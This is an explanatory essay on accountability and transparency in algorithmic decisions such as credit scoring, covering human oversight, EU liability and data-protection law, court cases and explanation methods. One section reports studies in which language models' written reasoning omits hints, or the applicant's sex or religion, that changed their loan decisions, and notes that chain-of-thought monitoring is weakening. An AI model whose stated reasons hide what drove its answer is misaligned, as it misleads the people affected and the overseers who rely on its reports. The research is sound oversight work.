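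Penalties for overriding an algorithm can be subtle. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, while agreeing takes one click. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also strengthens officials' incentive to follow the machine when in doubt, which worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A bank could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions. It could also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. Green cites studies in which this improved the results, though the bank loses much of the time that the algorithm was meant to save.

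AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) recounts law professor Adam Samaha's argument that overworked officials may have good reasons to rubber-stamp recommendations, because approving them without much thought can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost. That may be true of routine approvals, but an agency can't present officials as a safeguard if they only rubber-stamp recommendations.

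The EU AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For uses such as credit scoring, these duties apply from December 2027.

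The two articles cover information and authority fairly well, but they set no minimum time per case, don't specifically protect a reviewer whose manager dislikes overrides, and don't require a bank to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. Green proposes a similar requirement for public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm. A possible weakness of the proposal is that the public reviewers might also defer to the experts.

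Reviewing decisions one at a time becomes even less practical with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and looking only at overall patterns would miss too much. They suggest that the user set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its logs and improve the rules. A bank could let an agent collect payslips but require it to consult a clerk whenever a name on a debt record differs from the applicant's. Baum and colleagues think whoever sets the rules should have to answer for the results even without fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Users can only write rules for problems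 they think of, so inspecting the logs afterwards matters at least as much as setting the rules.

### Who pays for the harm

Naming a reviewer does not compensate the person harmed. In the EU, one route to compensation is product liability, which the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends to software. The directive replaces one from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

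Liability under the directive is strict, which means a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it did nothing wrong. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a company that develops software for its own use counts as the manufacturer of that software. The directive doesn't cover free open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

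This gives a legal answer to Matthias's argument about machines that learn. Victims can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame for a learning system's behaviour. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control. But something like a responsibility gap remains, because manufacturers aren't liable if they prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

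Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be hopeless for somebody with no access to the model, so a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. The court must also presume a defect, unless the defendant disproves it, in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of damage.
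- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that one is likely.

The last of these matters most for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and victims can benefit from the presumption without explaining how the system works internally. The directive also removes some of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them, so the problem of many hands matters less. A licence agreement also can't exclude liability to the victim.

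None of this helps the refused loan applicant, because the directive covers only death or injury, damage to property, and loss of private data. Suppose the applicant has to borrow 10,000 euros elsewhere at 9% interest instead of 5%. The extra 400 euros or so in the first year is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any injury or damage to property. According to the preamble, pure economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who developed a medically recognised depression might have a claim in principle, since injury includes psychological harm. They would then have to persuade a court that the credit score lacked the safety people can expect, a test that fits poorly because the scoring formula was never meant to keep anyone safe.

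The directive leaves other claims open, for instance under data protection or discrimination law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to link fault to harm in claims under national law by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

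### Workday and Air Canada

When a decision system discriminates, another question is whether the provider should pay or only the deployer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that British law leaves technology companies far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

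An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether existing law can hold the provider liable. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled. He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). It would be hard to prove much from any single rejection, but by suing the vendor, Mobley can try to show a pattern across all of them.

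The first obstacle was that federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had given Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because a spreadsheet plays no part in the selection. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes giving this task to software from giving it to a person. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that no human had looked at the application.

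In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which allowed other applicants aged 40 and over whom the tools had screened out since September 2020 to learn of the case and join it. Their shared question is whether the tools have a disparate impact, meaning that they disproportionately disadvantage older applicants, intentionally or not. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

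In 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" and suggested that it could expose the company to the laws of all fifty states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June the court refused to dismiss the disability claims and the claims under California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). At the start of July 2026 the case was going ahead, and no court had decided whether the tools discriminate.

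The ruling on the agent theory thus decides who can be sued, at a stage where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other courts don't have to follow it. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers make the hiring decisions. If the court accepts that defence, the vendor will benefit from its customers' human reviewers, even if they hardly ever disagree with the software. If Mobley wins, employers will probably still be liable too, because using an agent does not normally free an employer from its own duties.

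A much smaller Canadian case dealt with a deployer that tried to blame the software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of a website for which the airline was responsible. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a court seems unlikely to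 accept the same excuse from a bank.

### The duty to inquire in British public law

Public authorities in Britain, unlike private companies, have a duty that might apply to officials who rely on an algorithm. The duty comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The old council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council wanted to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the short time left before the school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education decided that the new council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

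The Lords ruled against the minister. As Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

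Huq argues that the same duty covers decisions made with AI. Since February 2026, British data protection law has required special safeguards for significant decisions that are fully automated, but not for those in which a human is meaningfully involved. When an AI recommendation materially influences a decision of the second kind, Huq thinks officials must ask whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case, and that they must examine the tool more closely the more they rely on it. A benefits officer who follows a fraud score would then need some idea of how often the score is wrong. This seems more realistic than expecting the officer to spot each error, because the authority can test the tool once and give every officer the results.

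This duty is easy to meet, however. Authorities largely decide how much to inquire, and courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, since a tool's reliability may become so central to a decision that it would be irrational not to check it. But judges would have to agree, and an authority with a favourable accuracy report from the vendor might well persuade them that it had done enough.

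Asylum decisions could test Huq's argument. In October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend its AI tools for asylum cases, alleging errors, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Under Huq's argument, a refused applicant could ask a court to examine what the department knew about the tools' error rates when its caseworkers relied on them. If it knew very little, the court could quash the refusal and make the department decide again, though the applicant would not normally receive compensation.

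## Transparency: how a decision is explained and what the explanation shows

An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal first needs to know how it came about. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, define algorithmic transparency as the visibility of the factors behind a decision to lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people. A bank could claim to provide this in at least four ways:

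- It discloses that it uses an algorithm.
- It publishes how the algorithm works, for instance the formula or the code.
- It uses a model whose calculation a person can follow from the inputs to the score.
- It gives each applicant the reasons for their own decision.

A bank can do the first three without the last, and the applicant with 4.5 points may then never find out about the stranger's car loan. Another bank might give every applicant accurate reasons but keep its formula secret, perhaps because it fears people would game it. The law determines which of the four an applicant can insist on.

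Publishing the code of a learned model may reveal very little, because the lending criteria are in the numbers that the training program fitted to old loans. If the bank publishes those too, the loan rule's numbers are 2, −10 and 1, and readers can see at once what raises a score. A small neural network with the same three inputs and two layers of 100 units has 10,601 numbers. Readers could use them to compute anybody's score without understanding what raises it.

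In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for anyone to understand, and functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing the function makes only the second kind understandable. Rudin puts COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, in the second group, because its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company released it.

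### Interpretable models

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The loan rule is one, and so is a short decision tree. Rudin argues that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. COMPAS is the main example. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is

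1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
3. anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everybody else. Being easy to follow doesn't make the list fair. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, purely because of his age and sex. But anyone can see this and object to it, and a defendant could check in seconds whether the court had applied the list correctly.

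A program found these rules by minimising the following quantity:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the accuracy they would give up for a shorter list. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the past cases. Finding the best list is a hard search problem in general, but the program solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

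Short models also leave less room for wrong data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of files with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of files with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS questionnaires are common and have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that simple models predict less well, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, the kind lenders mostly have. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on the same data. Being able to read the model helped the team much more, because it exposed faults in the data that they could then fix.

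Later comparisons support this only in part. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. In *XNNTab* (2025), the results vary widely between datasets. It uses the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On one dataset, a weighted sum much like the loan rule scored 0.701, against 0.716 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On another, the weighted sum scored 0.358, too low for a bank to rely on, against 0.974 for XGBoost. But a single decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong interpretable model.

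It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. A bank would have to try several on its own loan data before concluding that interpretable methods are too inaccurate.

Some newer designs are almost as accurate as opaque models, though they are interpretable only in a loose sense. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents models that predict from past cases and show how much weight each case received. On 55 datasets, their average accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of an opaque counterpart's. A loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but couldn't follow how the neural network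 calculates the similarity between two borrowers.

Interpretable models may not help the people who use them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. If that holds for lending, a simple formula would help the applicant and the auditor more than the credit manager who reviews refusals.

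Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easy to justify for lending, since it would only require banks to find out what they gain from using a black box.

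### Post-hoc explanations and the Shapley value

If a bank uses a complex model anyway, it can apply a second method after the decision to produce a post-hoc explanation. LIME, for example, varies the applicant's inputs many times, reruns the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Gradient methods measure how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes. SHAP, perhaps the most widely used, calculates how much each input contributed to the score.

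SHAP relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a loan decision, the inputs are the members, and the quantity to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of some comparison applicant. The calculation starts with the comparison applicant's inputs and switches them to the real applicant's, one at a time. The effect of a switch may depend on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

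contribution of input j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs switched before j, and v(S) is the model's score after those switches. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores. The number of possible sets grows from 8 with three inputs to over a million with 20, so software usually has to estimate the average for models with many inputs.

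The terms of the loan rule don't interact, so each switch has the same effect in any order. This table compares the applicant who scored 4.5 (40,000 euros, a ratio of 0.45 and 1 year at the address) with two others.

| Comparison applicant | Their score | Income | Debt ratio | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: 50,000 euros, 0.30, 4 years | 11 | −2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Barely approved: 40,000 euros, 0.30, 1 year | 6 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

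Compared with the average applicant, the main reason for the refusal is the short time at the address. Compared with the barely approved one, the only reason is debt. Both rows are correct, but they would lead the applicant to question different things. An applicant told that debt was the problem will probably check the debt figure and may find the stranger's car loan. An applicant told about the address may start to wonder whether the rule disadvantages immigrants. SHAP usually averages over many past applicants, but somebody still has to pick them, and a bank that would rather not discuss its address rule could pick applicants who had also just moved.

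The answer also depends on whether the method explains the score or the decision. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the method again starts from the average applicant. After any two of the three switches, the score is still at least 6 and the loan is approved. The third switch causes the refusal, whichever input it changes. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a contribution of −1/3. The address is therefore as important as the debt ratio in explaining the decision, although it was twice as important in explaining the score.

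### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. It needs no comparison applicant, and the bank can give one without revealing its formula. If only one input changes, the refused applicant would have reached 6 points with any of these:

- a debt ratio of 0.30 instead of 0.45
- an income of 47,500 euros instead of 40,000
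- 2.5 years at the current address instead of 1

The formula doesn't determine which change is "smallest", such as whether 7,500 euros is a smaller change than another 18 months at the same address. As Rudin points out, the answer differs from person to person, and the bank may not know enough about the applicant to judge. Several small changes might be easier than one large one. For example, an income of 42,500 euros, a ratio of 0.40 and 1.5 years also add up to 6 points.

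Changing one input at a time can also lead to bad advice, because the inputs are connected. A ratio of 0.45 on an income of 40,000 euros means repayments of 18,000 euros a year. If the applicant gets a raise to 45,000 euros and the repayments stay the same, the ratio drops to 0.40, and the score is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. The applicant therefore needs a raise 2,500 euros smaller than the one given in the explanation.

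In this case, the applicant needs only a corrected debt figure, not a raise. A counterfactual is based on the recorded data, whether or not they are correct, so it can reveal the mistake only if the bank also states the figures it used.

### What limits these methods

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that was completely faithful would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which cases those are.

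An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can still be wrong about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. A defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know which inputs went into it, although, as in the mortgage case, the tool could still be harmful without using race.

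This objection applies best to explanations that imitate a model. Shapley values are calculated from the model itself, and the trouble comes from what people infer from them. If low income took 2 points off an applicant's score, it doesn't follow that a slightly higher income would have raised the score, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves.

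Some methods explain an applicant's score by assigning each input a contribution to it. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each one gets the contribution it would have had by itself. SHAP is both complete and linear. A theorem shows that for reasonably flexible models, including most neural networks, using the contributions from any such method to predict whether raising an input would raise the score is not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

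Income can contribute the same amount to an applicant's score in two networks even if a raise would increase the score in one and lower it in the other. Suppose both networks give 2 points less for an income of 40,000 euros than for 50,000. In the first, the score rises steadily in between, so an applicant who goes from 40,000 to 45,000 gains a point. In the second, the score falls until 45,000 and then climbs steeply, so the same raise lowers the applicant's score. The contribution of income is −2 in both cases because it depends only on the scores at 40,000 and 50,000.

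The theorem is about the worst case. The natural reading will be right for many models, but the contributions alone don't show when it is. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. A contribution of zero is no more reliable, since the model may still react strongly to that input. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

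The loan rule doesn't have this problem because it is simple enough that the contributions reveal its weights. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. To find out whether a raise would help, the bank can score the same applicant with an income of 41,000 euros, 42,000 euros and so on.

Ranking inputs by importance is also a problem when two of them carry much the same information. A model can then predict equally well by relying mainly on either one, and chance may determine which it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in this situation no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in a definite place. For example, if a bank retrained a credit model 20 times on the same data, and income and debt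 ratio were strongly correlated, income might rank as the most important input in about half the versions and debt ratio in the rest. Among 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings of this kind. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the contributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs can't be separated. This is more honest, but an average over 25 models doesn't describe the specific model that refused an applicant.

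Different methods can also disagree about the same model and the same person. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered this at work. One had seen a loan refusal that a past bankruptcy made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another. The researchers measured disagreement in several ways, most simply by the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The reasons a bank gives applicants could therefore depend on which method its staff prefer.

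All of this assumes that the bank wants to explain its decisions truthfully. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can be deliberately designed to make a discriminatory model look fair. An applicant who receives only the explanation cannot detect this.

### Do language models report their reasons?

A language model can write out its reasoning in plain English before it answers, so a bank that uses one seems to avoid these difficulties. Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought. It is faithful if it includes what actually determined the answer.

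In the standard test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one answer, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes to match the hint and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In tests of this kind in 2025, Anthropic found that reasoning models often didn't mention the hints they had used.

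Many models produce a long working text, which users may not see, and then a shorter visible answer. The working text often mentions influences that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 models whose weights are public. Only the working text acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of these cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. A bank that stores only the final answers would lose most of the evidence of such influence, and a refused applicant who receives only the answer would also lack it.

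In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from 2025 act as loan officers on up to 2,500 invented applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex, and looked for characteristics that changed the decisions but were seldom cited in the models' reasoning. Five of the seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points while seldom citing sex. Two models approved applications written in formal language 3 to 4 points more often, which could disadvantage recent immigrants.

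The clearest example comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications, identical except for a sentence about religion, the model refused one and approved the other. It described the debt ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal, but as acceptable in the approval because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. Across the pairs in which religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. Each explanation would look sensible to a credit manager who reads one file at a time.

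These effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some changes to the applications may have altered more than the intended characteristic. The method also finds only factors that a person or another language model proposed for testing. But it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own decisions, and a bank could run it on its own system without access to the model's weights.

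Reasoning may be even less complete when a model works as an agent and collects its own information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models signs of a user's opinions before asking about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Depending on the set-up, roughly half the answers matched the user's opinions. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer. Every model's reasoning did so less often when the sign came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the user's message contained the same words. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A lending agent that fetches payslips and bank statements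 would also get most of its information through tools, though the experiment did not test loan decisions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some later training makes them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models suggest the same, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

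Training might counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This helped in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in others. However, reasoning can predict a refusal very well and still omit the applicant's religion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern about the whole field, which is that each training method improves one measure of faithfulness and the gain may disappear under another.

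### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining the network's internal activity instead of its text. One tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict from this activity whether, for example, the network is about to give an unsafe response. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into a larger number of simpler features that people may be able to name. XNNTab models, which are small networks for tabular data, include a sparse autoencoder so that people can interpret what the network has learned.

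In large language models, the methods work best for a factor that somebody already suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who found that internal representations of race and sex influence hiring decisions. A bank with access to a model's internals could look for such a representation and test whether suppressing it changes who gets a loan. That test would still fall far short of identifying every reason for a single refusal. OpenAI notes that developers could monitor models through their internal activity, but so far it has also relied on the models' written reasoning.

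## What the law lets an affected person demand

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sixth requirement was that algorithms should not leave innocent victims helpless. The applicant whom the loan rule refused because of a stranger's car loan is a victim of this kind. To put things right, the applicant needs to

- learn that an algorithm played a part in the refusal,
- find out the reasons,
- reach a person with the power to review the case,
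- have the wrong debt figure corrected, and
- get a new decision.

In the EU, most of the rights to these things come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank can therefore automate credit decisions on the basis of contract or consent, but it must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

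In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. Banks would find it easier to rely on the contract exception, but applicants would keep the right to human review.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply if the credit manager signs every refusal. European regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement, but an applicant can't tell how long the manager spent on the file.

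The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related problem in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency said that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. On that view, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank probably didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency had no decision to explain. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when a bank's manager relies heavily on the bank's own score.

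For consumer loans, this question largely doesn't arise under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. A lender that refuses someone because of an entry in a credit database must also say which database it used. In the example, this would lead the applicant to the agency that mixed up the records.

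### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision if they ask for it. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The CJEU settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

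In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025), a phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the agency provided nothing further. CK sued again after the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty.

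The Vienna court that heard the new case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For the loan rule, that would mean disclosing the three inputs, the formula, the points for each input (8, −4.5 and 1) and the rule that any period over five years at an address counts as five. The expert also wanted CK to see scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

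The CJEU took a less technical approach. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

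The court also held that trade secrecy is not a complete defence. A company that considers some of the information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National laws may not deny access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law did.

The court did not assess particular explanation methods, but its standard suggests how they would fare.

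| What the bank provides | Enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | No | It doesn't show how the bank applied it to this person |
| The recorded inputs and the points for each | Probably | The applicant can see which data counted and how much |
| A counterfactual without the recorded inputs | Doubtful | It may mention only one of the inputs the bank used |
| A counterfactual with the recorded inputs | Probably, for a simple rule | It shows the data and what would have changed the result |
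| Shapley values alone | Doubtful | They depend on the comparison applicant and may mislead about what would help |
| A language model's written reasoning | Doubtful | It may omit what determined the answer |

The words "actually applied" are probably the hardest part of the standard to meet. LIME describes only an approximation of the procedure, so a bank could use it in good faith and still give some applicants the wrong reason. An interpretable model makes compliance much easier, which gives lenders a legal incentive to use one, as Rudin advises.

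The case also shows how slow these rights can be to enforce. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and few people would go to this much trouble over a phone contract. The Vienna court then had to decide what the agency must tell CK, because the CJEU only interprets the law.

### From an explanation to a new decision

If the bank tells the applicant that it recorded a debt ratio of 0.45, the applicant can use Article 16 of the GDPR to demand that the bank and the credit agency correct that figure. The correction raises the score to 6.5 points.

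The applicant still has no right to the loan. Under Article 22, a person at the bank has to consider the objection, but the GDPR doesn't say what the bank must then decide, and lenders are generally free to turn people down. The bank could also have raised its threshold to 7 since the first decision. In practice, a bank that approves everyone else with 6.5 points would struggle to justify another refusal. An applicant who faces a vaguer standard, such as "overall impression", has much less evidence to support an objection.

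The EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When a deployer uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it will probably help job applicants more than borrowers.

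It isn't entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed to December 2027. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed chapter. A job applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face the objection that those rules don't apply yet.

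### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people. It is also the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. If it detected possible fraud or the ratings were too low, it deactivated the driver's account. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement that "there was no human assessment". Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority says that these deactivations were temporary, but persistently low ratings led to permanent ones. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

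The authority found that Uber had violated the GDPR by making fully automated decisions that the regulation prohibits and by not telling drivers enough about them. This lack of information made the decisions harder to challenge, since a driver who doesn't know that software made a decision has no reason to ask for a human review.

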